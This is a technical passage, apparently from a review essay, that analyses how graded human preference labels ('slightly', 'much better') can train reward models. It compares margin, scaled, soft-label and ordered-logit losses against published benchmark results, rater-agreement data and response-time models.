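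Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, state the condition under which single labels work. Write $Z$ for the number that stands for a label, such as 1 for "output 1 is better", 0.5 for a tie and 0 for "output 2 is better". The average label must equal the share of the population that prefers output 1:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] = P(1 \succ 2)$$

If 80% of people prefer output 1, for example, raters could call it better 60% of the time and call a tie 40% of the time. A tie counts as 0.5, so the average is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The loss is linear in $Z$, so with unlimited data these labels would produce the same rewards as binary labels.

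The benefit is less noise. In this example, a binary label has a variance of 0.16 and a label with a tie option has a variance of 0.06, so one label with a tie option is worth almost three binary ones. With five options in steps of 0.25, raters could meet the condition by answering 0.75 in 80% of cases and 1 in the rest. The variance would then be 0.01, so one label would be worth 16 binary ones. But this is the most favourable case, and it requires every rater to have a good idea of how divided other people are.

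Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the output. That would make the labels fit the loss, but raters would then be judging how many people would agree instead of how much better an output is. If two outputs differ only by one misspelt word, the difference is small but almost everybody prefers the correct output, so a rater following this guideline should not call that output "slightly better".

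A rater who ignores the guideline and reports a slight preference would give that pair a target gap of 1.10. This is wrong as a prediction of choices, since it implies that one person in four prefers the misspelling. But it measures the difference in quality much more accurately than the large gap that unanimous binary labels would produce. Soft labels can therefore convey preference strength if the developer treats the targets as chosen gaps rather than probabilities.

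### The ordered-logit model

The ordered-logit model extends the threshold model of ties by adding more thresholds, so that the size of the perceived gap determines the label. With three strengths in each direction and a tie, there are seven labels $z$ from −3 to 3, separated by six thresholds:

$$\zeta_{-3} < \zeta_{-2} < \zeta_{-1} < \zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$$

There is no $\zeta_0$, because a tie takes up the whole interval from $\zeta_{-1}$ to $\zeta_1$. The probability that the perceived gap is above a threshold is σ(Δ − ζ), so the probability of each label is a difference between two such terms:

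$$\begin{aligned}
P(3) &= \sigma(\Delta-\zeta_3)\\
P(2) &= \sigma(\Delta-\zeta_2)-\sigma(\Delta-\zeta_3)\\
P(1) &= \sigma(\Delta-\zeta_1)-\sigma(\Delta-\zeta_2)\\
P(0) &= \sigma(\Delta-\zeta_{-1})-\sigma(\Delta-\zeta_1)\\
P(-1) &= \sigma(\Delta-\zeta_{-2})-\sigma(\Delta-\zeta_{-1})\\
P(-2) &= \sigma(\Delta-\zeta_{-3})-\sigma(\Delta-\zeta_{-2})\\
P(-3) &= 1-\sigma(\Delta-\zeta_{-3})
\end{aligned}$$

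The seven probabilities add up to 1 because each threshold's term is added once and subtracted once. The following table shows them for thresholds of ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3.

| Label | Gap of 0 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 much better | 4.7% | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| Output 1 better | 13.5% | 25.8% | 31.8% |
| Output 1 slightly better | 19.5% | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| Tie | 24.5% | 19.5% | 4.7% |
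| Output 2 slightly better | 19.5% | 10.7% | 1.8% |
| Output 2 better | 13.5% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Output 2 much better | 4.7% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues train a reward model and its thresholds together, using the negative log probability of the observed label as the loss. They call this the first principled framework for graded labels in reward modelling. The statistical model is much older than its use in training neural reward models. *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, a 2012 review, credits Agresti with adapting it to graded comparisons in 1992.

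With the thresholds in the table, the recipe pair has a loss of 2.13 and a pull of 0.88, the same as under the margin loss. The values match because the strongest label has probability σ(Δ − ζ₃), which makes its loss a margin loss with the highest threshold as the margin.

For weaker labels, the two methods differ. The loss for "slightly better" can be rewritten as

$$-\log P(1) = -\log\sigma(\Delta-\zeta_1) - \log\sigma(\zeta_2-\Delta) - \log\big(1-e^{\zeta_1-\zeta_2}\big)$$

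The first term is a margin loss with a margin of $\zeta_1$. The second, which the margin loss lacks, penalises gaps so large that the rater should have said "better". The third does not depend on the reward gap, but it keeps the two thresholds from merging. The pull on the reward gap is $\sigma(\zeta_1-\Delta) - \sigma(\Delta-\zeta_2)$, which is zero halfway between the thresholds. In the example, the pull is zero at a gap of 1 for "slightly better" and at 2.25 for "better".

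With one symmetric pair of thresholds, $\zeta_1 = \alpha$ and $\zeta_{-1} = -\alpha$, the possible outcomes are a win for either output or a tie, and their probabilities are those of the Rao–Kupper tie model. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) lists this model and the Bradley–Terry model, which has a single threshold at zero, as special cases of the same family.

Agresti's other model, the one that reduces to Davidson's, instead applies the logistic formula to the odds between neighbouring labels.

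### Learning the thresholds

A developer can estimate the thresholds from the label frequencies instead of choosing them in advance. At a gap of 1 in the table, raters prefer output 1 to some degree 62.2% of the time and output 2 18.2% of the time. The log-odds of these shares are 0.5 and −1.5. If the thresholds are symmetric, the first log-odds equals Δ − ζ₁ and the second equals −Δ − ζ₁, so the only solution is a gap Δ of 1 and a threshold ζ₁ of 0.5. With one label per pair, the reward model has to combine evidence from similar pairs.

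Afsharrad and colleagues learn the distances between thresholds as exponentials, which are always positive, so the thresholds stay in order during training. They test a symmetric version, which sets $\zeta_{-k} = -\zeta_k$ and learns three numbers for a seven-label scale, and an asymmetric version, which learns all six thresholds separately. They prove that the thresholds must be symmetric if swapping the two outputs reverses the labels.

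They motivate the asymmetric version partly by suggesting that raters may be more cautious about strongly endorsing an output than about strongly criticising it. This explanation doesn't work well for comparisons, because calling output 1 much better than output 2 also means calling output 2 much worse. Asymmetric thresholds can represent a habit that depends on the order of the outputs. For example, inner thresholds of −0.3 and 0.7 instead of −0.5 and 0.5 describe raters who add 0.2 to the value of whichever output comes second. If the order is random, this habit is an error that a developer would want to keep out of the rewards.

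The model also assumes that each label comes from one rater's perceived gap. But Afsharrad and colleagues used HelpSteer2 labels averaged over three raters, so the model treats some split votes as ties. Averaging also makes the labels less noisy than individual judgments, which changes the unit of the rewards and thresholds.

### The all-threshold loss

Afsharrad and colleagues also test a loss that treats a label as a set of yes-or-no answers, one for each threshold. "Much better" means that the gap should be above all six thresholds. "Slightly better" means that it should be above the lowest four and below the other two. The loss adds up a Bradley–Terry-style penalty for each threshold:

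$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}} = \sum_{\zeta \text{ below } z} -\log\sigma(\Delta-\zeta) \;+ \sum_{\zeta \text{ above } z} -\log\sigma(\zeta-\Delta)$$

(The formula in the paper puts one threshold on the wrong side for positive labels, which contradicts the paper's own label probabilities. The version here corrects this.)

The all-threshold loss penalizes serious mistakes more heavily. If the model scores the recipe without yeast 3 higher, the "much better" label has a pull of 5.2, compared with 1.0 under the ordered-logit loss. However, the all-threshold loss is no longer the likelihood of a label, because it treats the six answers as independent, although a rater who says "much better" answers all six at once.

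### Slight preferences and conflicting labels

The methods differ most in how they treat slight preferences. Suppose the model gives a gap of 3 to a pair that the rater labelled "slightly better". The margin and scaled losses widen the gap, while soft labels and both threshold losses narrow it.

They also differ in how they weigh a strong preference against several slight ones. Suppose one rater calls output 1 "much better" and two call output 2 "slightly better". The last column of the table shows the gap with the lowest total loss. For "slightly better" and "much better" respectively, the strengths are 1 and 3 and the soft-label targets are 0.75 and 0.95. The thresholds are the same as before.

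| Method | Pull of "slightly better" at a gap of 3 | Best gap for the three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.05 | −0.69 |
| Margin loss | 0.12 | −1.03 |
| Scaled loss | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Soft labels | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Ordered logit | −0.74 | 0.09 |
| All-threshold loss | −1.20 | 0.39 |

The margin loss favours the output with two slight preferences even more strongly than plain Bradley–Terry does. Under the margin loss, a label's pull can't exceed 1, however large the margin, so one strong label can't outweigh two opposing labels that also have margins to reach. Scaling weights the votes three to two and puts output 1 ahead. Soft labels and the ordered-logit model rate the two outputs nearly equal. A developer who chooses among these losses is therefore also deciding how much a strong minority preference should count.

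### Why the thresholds need a penalty

If a reward model can place every training pair's reward gap between the right thresholds, no finite rewards and thresholds minimize the ordered-logit loss. Suppose a pair labelled "slightly better" has a gap of 1, between thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5. The label's probability is 24% and its loss is 1.41. Doubling all the rewards and thresholds gives a gap of 2 between thresholds of 1 and 3, which lowers the loss to 0.77. Multiplying them by ten instead lowers it to 0.01.

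Scaling up all the scores and thresholds by the same factor has the same effect as raising β, because the raters' errors become small compared with the distances between thresholds. Training therefore pushes the model towards describing a rater who never makes a mistake. Contradictory labels would normally prevent this, because a gap on the wrong side of a threshold adds a loss that grows in proportion to the factor. But a large network trained on one label per pair can come close to fitting every label. The all-threshold loss has the same problem, and so does plain Bradley–Terry when the model can rank every pair correctly.

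Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. Without it, the rewards and thresholds kept growing throughout training, especially the outer thresholds. With λ = 1, the thresholds settled within the first 100,000 training steps. With λ = 0.1, they took longer to settle and moved in sudden jumps, so the researchers avoided evaluating versions of the model saved during a jump.

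They say the penalty ensures a finite solution, but this claim seems too strong. The penalty limits the thresholds, but the loss for "much better" keeps falling as the reward gap grows, as it does under the margin loss. Their rewards did stabilise in practice, with average training scores of about 0 to 2 for chosen outputs and −2 to −4 for rejected ones.

Using the penalty still requires the developer to choose its weight, λ. The data largely determine the relative spacing of the thresholds, but λ partly determines their absolute size and the size of the reward gaps. A developer who changes λ may therefore need to adjust τ before training a policy on the rewards.

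## Do graded labels improve reward models?

Researchers usually test graded labels by training reward models on the same comparisons with different losses, then counting how often each model gives the better output the higher score. Meta's developers did this for Llama 2's helpfulness reward model, training it without a margin, with margins of up to 1, and with margins of up to 3.

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
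|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Up to 1 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Up to 3 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The larger margin raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on pairs with the strongest label and lowered it by 0.2 points on near-ties. Overall accuracy rose by at most half a point, partly because most test pairs had weaker labels.

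A half-point difference could easily be chance. The developers held back 1,000 pairs from each of 14 weekly batches of labels, giving 14,000 test pairs. If two reward models rank one in ten of those pairs differently, half a point is just under two standard errors. Variation between training runs would add to the uncertainty. The pattern across the labels is easier to believe than the overall difference, because the margin loss pushes scores further apart for pairs with strong labels than for near-ties.

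Meta's developers argued that accuracy on clearly different outputs matters most for improving the chatbot. But as the chatbot improved, raters were increasingly choosing between two good answers, so over the 14 batches the share of "significantly better" labels fell and the share of "negligibly better / unsure" labels rose sharply.

Llama 3's developers removed the margin because its benefit shrank as the dataset grew, though they gave no figures. The benefit may also have shrunk because they trained only on pairs labelled "significantly better" or "better", which left much less for the margin to distinguish.

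### The scaled loss on HelpSteer2

Wang and colleagues compared the losses on far less data, training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 6,766 pairs. They evaluated the reward models on RewardBench, whose overall score is the average of four category scores.

| Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
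| Margin | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 |
| Scaled | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 |

The scaled loss gained 1.2 points, equivalent to about 36 of the benchmark's 2,985 pairs. The margin loss matched plain Bradley–Terry overall but scored 4.1 points higher on safety and 3.1 points lower on reasoning. There is no obvious reason why a margin would have these effects. If they are ordinary variation between training runs, the scaled loss's advantage could be too.

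A second set of runs gives the scaled loss some support. Wang and colleagues first trained a model to predict each output's helpfulness score, from 0 to 4, and it reached 93.0. They then continued training it with each of the three losses. Bradley–Terry lowered the result to 92.7, the margin loss left it at 93.0, and the scaled loss raised it to 93.7.

These labels were also unusually clean. Wang and colleagues kept only the most similar labels for each pair and removed 10% of pairs just for having widely spread labels. Their filtering raised agreement between raters from 0.49 to 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though some of that rise was inevitable because they selected for similar labels. A developer with one label per pair would have noisier data, so the scaled loss would magnify more mistakes.

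### Testing the ordered-logit model

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad and colleagues compared six ways of using graded labels. They trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3, and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, a similar benchmark that sorts its pairs by difficulty. This gives 12 combinations of dataset, base model and benchmark. The last two columns of the table average the results over datasets and base models.

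| Method | Combinations won, out of 12 | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric thresholds | 7 | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Scaled loss | 2 | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Margin loss | 1 | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| All-threshold loss | 1 | 75.3% | 60.7% |
| Ordered logit, asymmetric thresholds | 0 | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| Soft labels | 1 | 73.8% | 59.9% |

The symmetric ordered-logit model did best overall, by 1.7 points on RewardBench and 1.0 on RM-Bench. But each result comes from a single training run, and the asymmetric version's results are a reason to doubt differences of this size. That version learns six thresholds instead of three and can reproduce the symmetric solution exactly, yet it scored about 3.5 points lower on average. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as evidence that human preferences are symmetric. Symmetry would explain why the extra thresholds didn't help, but three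 extra thresholds are unlikely to cause that much overfitting on thousands of pairs. Unstable training or chance seems more likely to have lowered the scores.

The tuning may also have favoured the ordered-logit model. Afsharrad and colleagues chose the penalty on its thresholds separately for each base model and dataset, but they don't describe a similar search for the margin sizes, loss weights or soft-label targets. They also used 9,125 pairs from HelpSteer2, about 2,000 more than Wang and colleagues, and the difference matches the number of pairs whose labels averaged to zero. The ordered-logit model can treat these pairs as ties, but the margin and scaled losses require a winner, and Afsharrad and colleagues don't explain how they handled such pairs.

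### What happens when the grades are wrong?

Afsharrad and colleagues also retrained the symmetric model on deliberately corrupted HelpSteer2 labels. In one version, they moved some labels one level up or down at random. In the other, they replaced labels with random ones.

| Share of labels corrupted | RewardBench, moved one level | RewardBench, random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
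| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving all the labels by one level gave a slightly higher score than leaving them unchanged. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that the learned thresholds absorb systematic biases, but the labels moved up or down at random, so there was no consistent bias to absorb.

A simpler explanation is that moving a label by one level never reverses the winner. "Slightly better" becomes either "better" or a tie, and "much better" either stays the same or becomes "better". RewardBench tests only which output scores higher, and the corrupted labels still contain most of that information. They also retain some information about strength, so the experiment doesn't prove that the grades are useless, though it suggests that the benchmark score depends little on their accuracy. The scores in the middle column vary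 by almost 4 points with no clear trend, which is another sign of large differences between runs.

### The missing baseline and the size of errors

The main tables in *Beyond Binary Preferences* compare ways of using graded labels, but they leave out plain Bradley–Terry, so they can't show whether any of these methods works better than ignoring the grades.

Afsharrad and colleagues make that comparison separately for one base model, Llama 3.1, trained on HelpSteer2. Plain Bradley–Terry ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly, and the symmetric ordered-logit model ranked 282 wrongly, 35% fewer. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that graded labels help, although it again comes from one run of each method. The count is hard to reconcile with the main results. If the benchmark has 2,985 pairs, 282 errors mean 90.6% accuracy, but the main table gives 84.3% for the same method, base model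 and dataset. The 84.3% is an average over categories, which may explain part of the difference. The two evaluations may also have used different saved versions of the model.

Afsharrad and colleagues emphasise another result, that the ordered-logit model's errors were 87% smaller than those of plain Bradley–Terry. When plain Bradley–Terry scored the wrong output higher, the gap averaged 3.83, compared with 0.50 for the ordered-logit model.

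These are raw rewards, with no correction for differences in scale. The penalty on the thresholds limits the scale of the ordered-logit model's rewards, but nothing similar limits plain Bradley–Terry. Dividing all the Bradley–Terry rewards by 7.6 would reduce the average error to 0.50 without changing any rankings. It would also reduce the largest errors from about 20 to 2.6, close to the ordered-logit model's 2.5 or so. The 87% fall could therefore be due entirely to the difference in scale.

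A fairer measure would divide the average gap on wrongly ranked pairs by the average gap on correctly ranked ones. Improving this ratio is more likely to help a policy than shrinking all the rewards, because developers can already do that themselves or raise the penalty weight τ instead.

### Can the model predict the label?

Predicting the graded label is a better test of whether a reward model has learned preference strength, because the prediction depends on the size of the gap between the two responses' rewards. Afsharrad and colleagues tried this on 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs. The margin, scaled and soft-label methods don't learn thresholds, so the researchers fitted thresholds to those models' reward gaps after training.

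| Method | Exact label | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| Margin loss, thresholds added later | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft labels, thresholds added later | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Scaled loss, thresholds added later | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Always predicting a tie | about 22% | about 55% |

The last row is not from the paper. It assumes the test pairs have the same mix of labels as the dataset Wang and colleagues describe, in which 22% averaged to zero and 33% were slight preferences.

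The ordered-logit model clearly does better than always predicting a tie, so it has learned something about strength. A figure of 29.7% is also less disappointing than it looks. With thresholds of ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, even a model that knew the true gap was 1 could predict a single rater's exact label only 26% of the time. (Averaging several raters' labels, as HelpSteer2 does, should make prediction somewhat easier.)

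The other three methods did worse than always predicting a tie, which suggests a problem with how the researchers added the thresholds. They fitted the thresholds to gaps on the training pairs, which the reward models had already seen for five epochs (passes through the data). Gaps can be much larger on familiar pairs than on new ones, so these thresholds may be badly placed for the test. Fitting them on separate pairs would make the comparison fairer. The ordered-logit model had a milder version of the same problem; it predicted 60.2% of the training pairs exactly.

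Afsharrad and colleagues also report that about 55% of predictions were exact and 85% were within one level. Those figures are for validation data from HelpSteer3, so they don't contradict the lower ones.

### Margins without human strength labels

Widening the gap between a reward model's scores for chosen and rejected responses might help whether or not raters report how strong their preferences are. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Skywork-Reward* with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and about 80,000 pairs. Their losses apply the same rule to every pair, and $m$ in the table is one fixed margin for the whole dataset.

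| Loss | Effect on the reward gap | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Widens it, with a pull that fades gradually | 93.8 |
| Bradley–Terry with a temperature | Divides every gap by the same number in the loss | 93.7 |
| Focal loss | Concentrates training on pairs that the model ranks wrongly or narrowly | 93.6 |
| Hinge loss | Widens it until it reaches $m$, then stops | 93.3 |
| Margin mean squared error | Pulls it towards $m$ from either side | 92.3 |

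None of the alternatives beat plain Bradley–Terry. The temperature, which acts as a global β, made almost no difference. The loss that gives every pair the same target gap, however much better the winner is, had the worst result in the table. Graded margins could still help because they let the target vary, but this result suggests that any benefit comes from the differences between labels, not from wider gaps in general.

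The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of loss. The same base model scored 88.1 when Liu and colleagues trained it on a public collection of 700,000 pairs, and 93.8 with their smaller selection. They later learned that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with RewardBench. Removing the affected pairs raised the score to 94.3, a larger change than switching between Bradley–Terry and focal loss. Further filtering raised it to 96.3, but they said they could not tell whether such high scores reflected better rewards or overfitting to the benchmark.

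Language models can also supply the grades. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes an earlier project, INF-ORM, in which GPT-4o rated how much better the chosen output was. The developers weighted the three levels of preference strength 1, 3 and 10, a much steeper scale than Wang and colleagues used. The best ratio is still unknown, and benchmarks that test only the order of outputs are a poor way to find it.

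### Do the chatbots improve?

Better benchmark scores matter only if they lead to better policies. Wang and colleagues tested this directly, which is rare, by using the three losses in DPO. They started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chatbot and also evaluated it with MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers out of 10.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
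| None | 8.22 | 38.1% | 55.7% |
| DPO, Bradley–Terry | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| DPO, margin loss | 8.58 | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| DPO, scaled loss | 8.74 | 41.0% | 52.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the scaled version performed best, but the differences are tiny. The trained chatbots' AlpacaEval 2 figures have standard errors of about 1.7 points, and their Arena-Hard figures have 95% intervals of about ±3 points. The clearest lead is on MT-Bench, which the researchers also used to choose the checkpoint of each chatbot to evaluate.

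The margin was unlikely to work as intended in this experiment because Wang and colleagues used a penalty weight τ of only 0.001 with the margin loss. Even if training multiplied the odds of the chosen output against the rejected one by $e^{100}$, the implied reward gap would be 0.1, far below a margin of 1, 2 or 3. With gaps close to zero, the pull is about 0.95 for "much better" and 0.73 for "slightly better". The margin loss therefore behaved almost like a scaled loss with weights of 1.3 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better".

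Reinforcement learning produced a much better chatbot, which scored 85.0% on Arena-Hard. But the main runs used only the best reward model, which Wang and colleagues had trained with the scaled loss and then improved further, so these runs can't be used to compare the losses.

### Keeping or discarding weak preferences

A developer can also use the grades only to choose training pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3. The argument for discarding weak preferences is that they are nearly random. All three Llama 2 reward models agreed with the raters on only 54–55% of the "negligibly better / unsure" pairs.

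To see what a developer loses by discarding comparisons with weaker labels, suppose raters follow the ordered-logit model and call an output "better" or "much better" only when they perceive a gap of at least 1.5. The next table compares training on those labels alone with training on the winner of every pair. The last column uses Fisher information about the true gap and assumes the developer knows the threshold.

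| True gap | Labels discarded | Better output's wins, all labels | Better output's wins, strong labels only | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | – | – | 2% |
| 1 | 55% | 73% | 83% | 23% |
| 3 | 17% | 95% | 99% | 67% |

For nearly equal outputs, the developer can discard almost two thirds of the labels and lose hardly any information about which output is better. The loss is much greater when the outputs differ widely in quality, but then it is rarely unclear which is better. Under these assumptions, Llama 3's filter is a sensible way to save training time.

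The filter is less suitable for learning the sizes of gaps. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the strong labels turns a true gap of 1 into 1.6 and a gap of 3 into 4.3, which is mostly a change of scale. More seriously, the filter removes most comparisons between nearly equal outputs, so the reward model gets less evidence that their scores should be close. Chen and colleagues' translation model, trained only on clear pairs, had this problem. The filter also wastes more of the labelling budget as the chatbot improves and near-ties become more common.

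Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, argue for keeping weak pairs but training on them differently. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models rate each output, and defined a pair's margin as the difference between its two ratings. When they trained separate chatbots with DPO on 5,000 pairs with large, medium or small margins, larger margins gave better results.

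They suggest that small differences can make DPO lower the probability of both outputs. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the outputs' log-probabilities, so training can reduce the loss even while making the chosen output less likely, as long as the rejected output's log-probability falls more. A separate reward model doesn't assign probabilities to outputs, so it can't fail this way, which limits what the experiment implies about reward models.

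Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the clearer pairs, starting with the largest differences. It then uses supervised fine-tuning on the 7,387 pairs with the smallest differences, which means training the chatbot to reproduce the preferred output and ignoring the rejected one. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Benchmark | DPO on all pairs | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 9.4% | 14.4% |
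| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 16.8% | 36.7% |
| Arena-Hard | 20.4% | 16.6% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.2 |

Pang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but the Arena-Hard score fell by almost 4 points. With a Mistral model, the Arena-Hard score hardly changed (10.0% to 10.2%), while the other scores rose.

The method is also sensitive to how many pairs count as weak. When Pang and colleagues raised the cutoff so that fine-tuning covered 18,653 pairs, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 6.5%, below that of ordinary DPO. With 30,653 pairs, it was 3.8%.

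They also tried discarding the 7,387 weakest pairs after the DPO stage, but fine-tuning on those pairs gave a notably higher length-corrected win rate. This shows that the outputs were useful for training, though the preferences may not have been, because fine-tuning uses only one output from each pair and the ratings were almost equal. Repeating the experiment with the rejected outputs would show whether it mattered which output the raters, here language models, had preferred.

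## How well can strength and confidence be measured?

Graded labels are useful for training only if "much better" means roughly the same thing from one pair to the next. Wang and colleagues report weighted kappas for HelpSteer2 of 0.489 before filtering and 0.878 afterwards. These measure agreement on both the winner and the strength of the preference.

Kappa compares the raters' average disagreement with the disagreement we would get by pairing their labels at random:

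$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{random}}}$$

Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily, usually by squaring the distance between labels. On a scale from −3 to 3, if two raters each call a different output "slightly better", their labels are 2 apart, which adds 4 to the total disagreement. If they each call a different output "much better", their labels are 6 apart, which adds 36. A kappa of 0.489 means the raters disagreed about half as much as they would if their labels were paired at random.

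The figure of 0.878 describes labels selected for their similarity, so the unfiltered figure is a better guide to what other developers should expect.

Weighted kappa can also be high when raters agree about strength only by chance. Suppose two raters always pick the same winner but choose a strength of 1, 2 or 3 at random. The average squared distance between their labels is 4/3, compared with 28/3 if the labels were paired at random, so kappa is 0.86. To measure agreement on strength alone, a developer would have to compare the strengths on pairs where the raters chose the same winner.

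### Do people repeat their strong preferences?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether people give the same graded labels twice. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A language model wrote one answer in each pair with access to personal information about the participant and the other without it. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

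| First label | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Both | 51 of 75 (68%) |

People repeated strong preferences more often, but a difference of 15 percentage points could easily be chance in a sample this small (p is about 0.17, even if we treat the answers as independent, though only ten people gave them all). People also failed to repeat a quarter of their strong preferences. Some of these changes may have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals.

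We can convert these rates into rough reward gaps if we ignore ties and assume that all the pairs in a row have the same gap. Someone who picks an answer with probability $q$ makes the same choice twice with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. A repeat rate of 74% implies a $q$ of 0.85 and a gap of 1.7, while 59% implies a $q$ of 0.71 and a gap of 0.9. By this estimate, the gap for "much better" is about twice the gap for "slightly better", whereas margins of 3 and 1 make it three times as large. But there were only 75 repeats, so the true ratio could be quite different.

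The test measured only whether people chose the same side, so it doesn't show whether ratings of "much better" stayed the same. The researchers judged slight preferences too inconsistent to use and kept only the strong ones, which left 291 of the 673 pairs on which people had expressed a preference.

### Different uses of the same words

Raters also differ in how readily they use strong labels. In *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), seven people compared videos from six AI video generators. They had to pick a video in each pair and call it "slightly", "clearly" or "much" better. Three of the seven judged all 750 pairs.

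| Rater | Much better | Clearly better | Slightly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-author of the study | 56.5% | 25.9% | 17.6% |
| Rater with a social science background | 37.5% | 21.6% | 40.9% |
| Rater with a mathematics background | 5.2% | 61.2% | 33.6% |

The three raters in the table saw the same videos, so the differences between them must come from the raters. Among all seven raters, the share of "much better" labels ranged from 5.2% to 62.6%, but the four not in the table judged at most 150 pairs each. The mathematician's choices were not unusual, since they matched one other rater's on 76% of shared pairs, compared with an average of 66.9% between raters.

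Inbasekar and colleagues call these labels confidence levels, although the words describe strength. "Slightly better" was also the label for pairs that looked equal, because there was no tie option. It could therefore come from a rater who is certain that one video is a little sharper or from one who is guessing. Asking about strength and confidence separately would distinguish these cases but require an extra click.

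For part of their analysis, the researchers weighted the three labels 3, 2 and 1. The co-author's votes then have an average weight of 2.39 and the mathematician's 1.72, which gives the co-author 39% more influence per vote, probably just from using strong words more freely. Fitting separate ordered-logit thresholds for each rater could correct for this, by treating "much better" as the strongest 5% of the mathematician's preferences and the strongest 57% of the co-author's.

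The co-author also judged all 750 pairs a second time and chose the same video in 89.7% of them. This is much higher than the 68% in the study of ChatGPT answers, but someone who helped build the benchmark is probably more consistent than a typical paid rater.

### What response time adds

Developers can also record how long each choice takes, which requires no extra work from raters. The usual way to relate time to preference strength is the drift–diffusion model from psychology. It assumes that the rater gathers noisy evidence about the two outputs until the evidence clearly favours one of them. After time $t$, the evidence is

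$$E(t) = \Delta t + B(t)$$

where Δ is the reward gap and $B(t)$ is a random walk in continuous time, with a variance of $t$. The rater picks output 1 if the evidence reaches a barrier at $a$ before it reaches $-a$, and picks output 2 if it reaches $-a$ first. The choice probability and the mean decision time are

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(2a\Delta), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a\tanh(a\Delta)}{\Delta}$$

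When the gap is 0, the mean time is $a^2$. If we ignore the times, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2a. The rationality coefficient can therefore be interpreted here as caution, since a rater with a higher barrier waits for more evidence, takes longer and makes fewer mistakes.

The following table sets the barrier to 1. The last two columns show the Fisher information about the gap from a single comparison.

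| Reward gap | Picks the better output | Mean time | Information, choice only | Information, choice and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 0.010 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.25 |

(In this model, the information from a timed choice happens to equal the mean time.)

Gaps of 3 and 4 produce nearly identical choices, but the mean response time is a third longer for the smaller gap. To tell these gaps apart by two standard errors, we would need about 2,500 choices per pair if we counted only mistakes, but about 31 if we used mean response times. When the outputs are equal, response time adds nothing, because it shows how large the gap is but not which output is better. Response time should therefore help most with lopsided pairs, where ordinary labels provide the least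 information about strength.

Response times can also separate β from the reward gap, which choices alone can't do. If choosing output 1 counts as +1 and choosing output 2 as −1, the average choice is $\tanh(a\Delta)$, and dividing it by the average time gives $\Delta/a$. The choices alone give $a\Delta$. Multiplying $a\Delta$ by $\Delta/a$ gives $\Delta^2$, and dividing $a\Delta$ by $\Delta/a$ gives $a^2$. The model fixes the size of the noise in the evidence at 1, which sets the unit of reward, so if one rater's evidence is twice as noisy as another's, the same difference in value will still look half as large for that rater.

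This is harder for chatbot outputs because the formulas describe the time spent deciding, but the measured time also includes reading. If reading adds 5 units to every time in the table, the ratio of average choice to average time is 0.187 for a gap of 3 and 0.190 for a gap of 4, so the difference almost disappears. A developer would have to subtract the reading time, which depends on the text and the rater.

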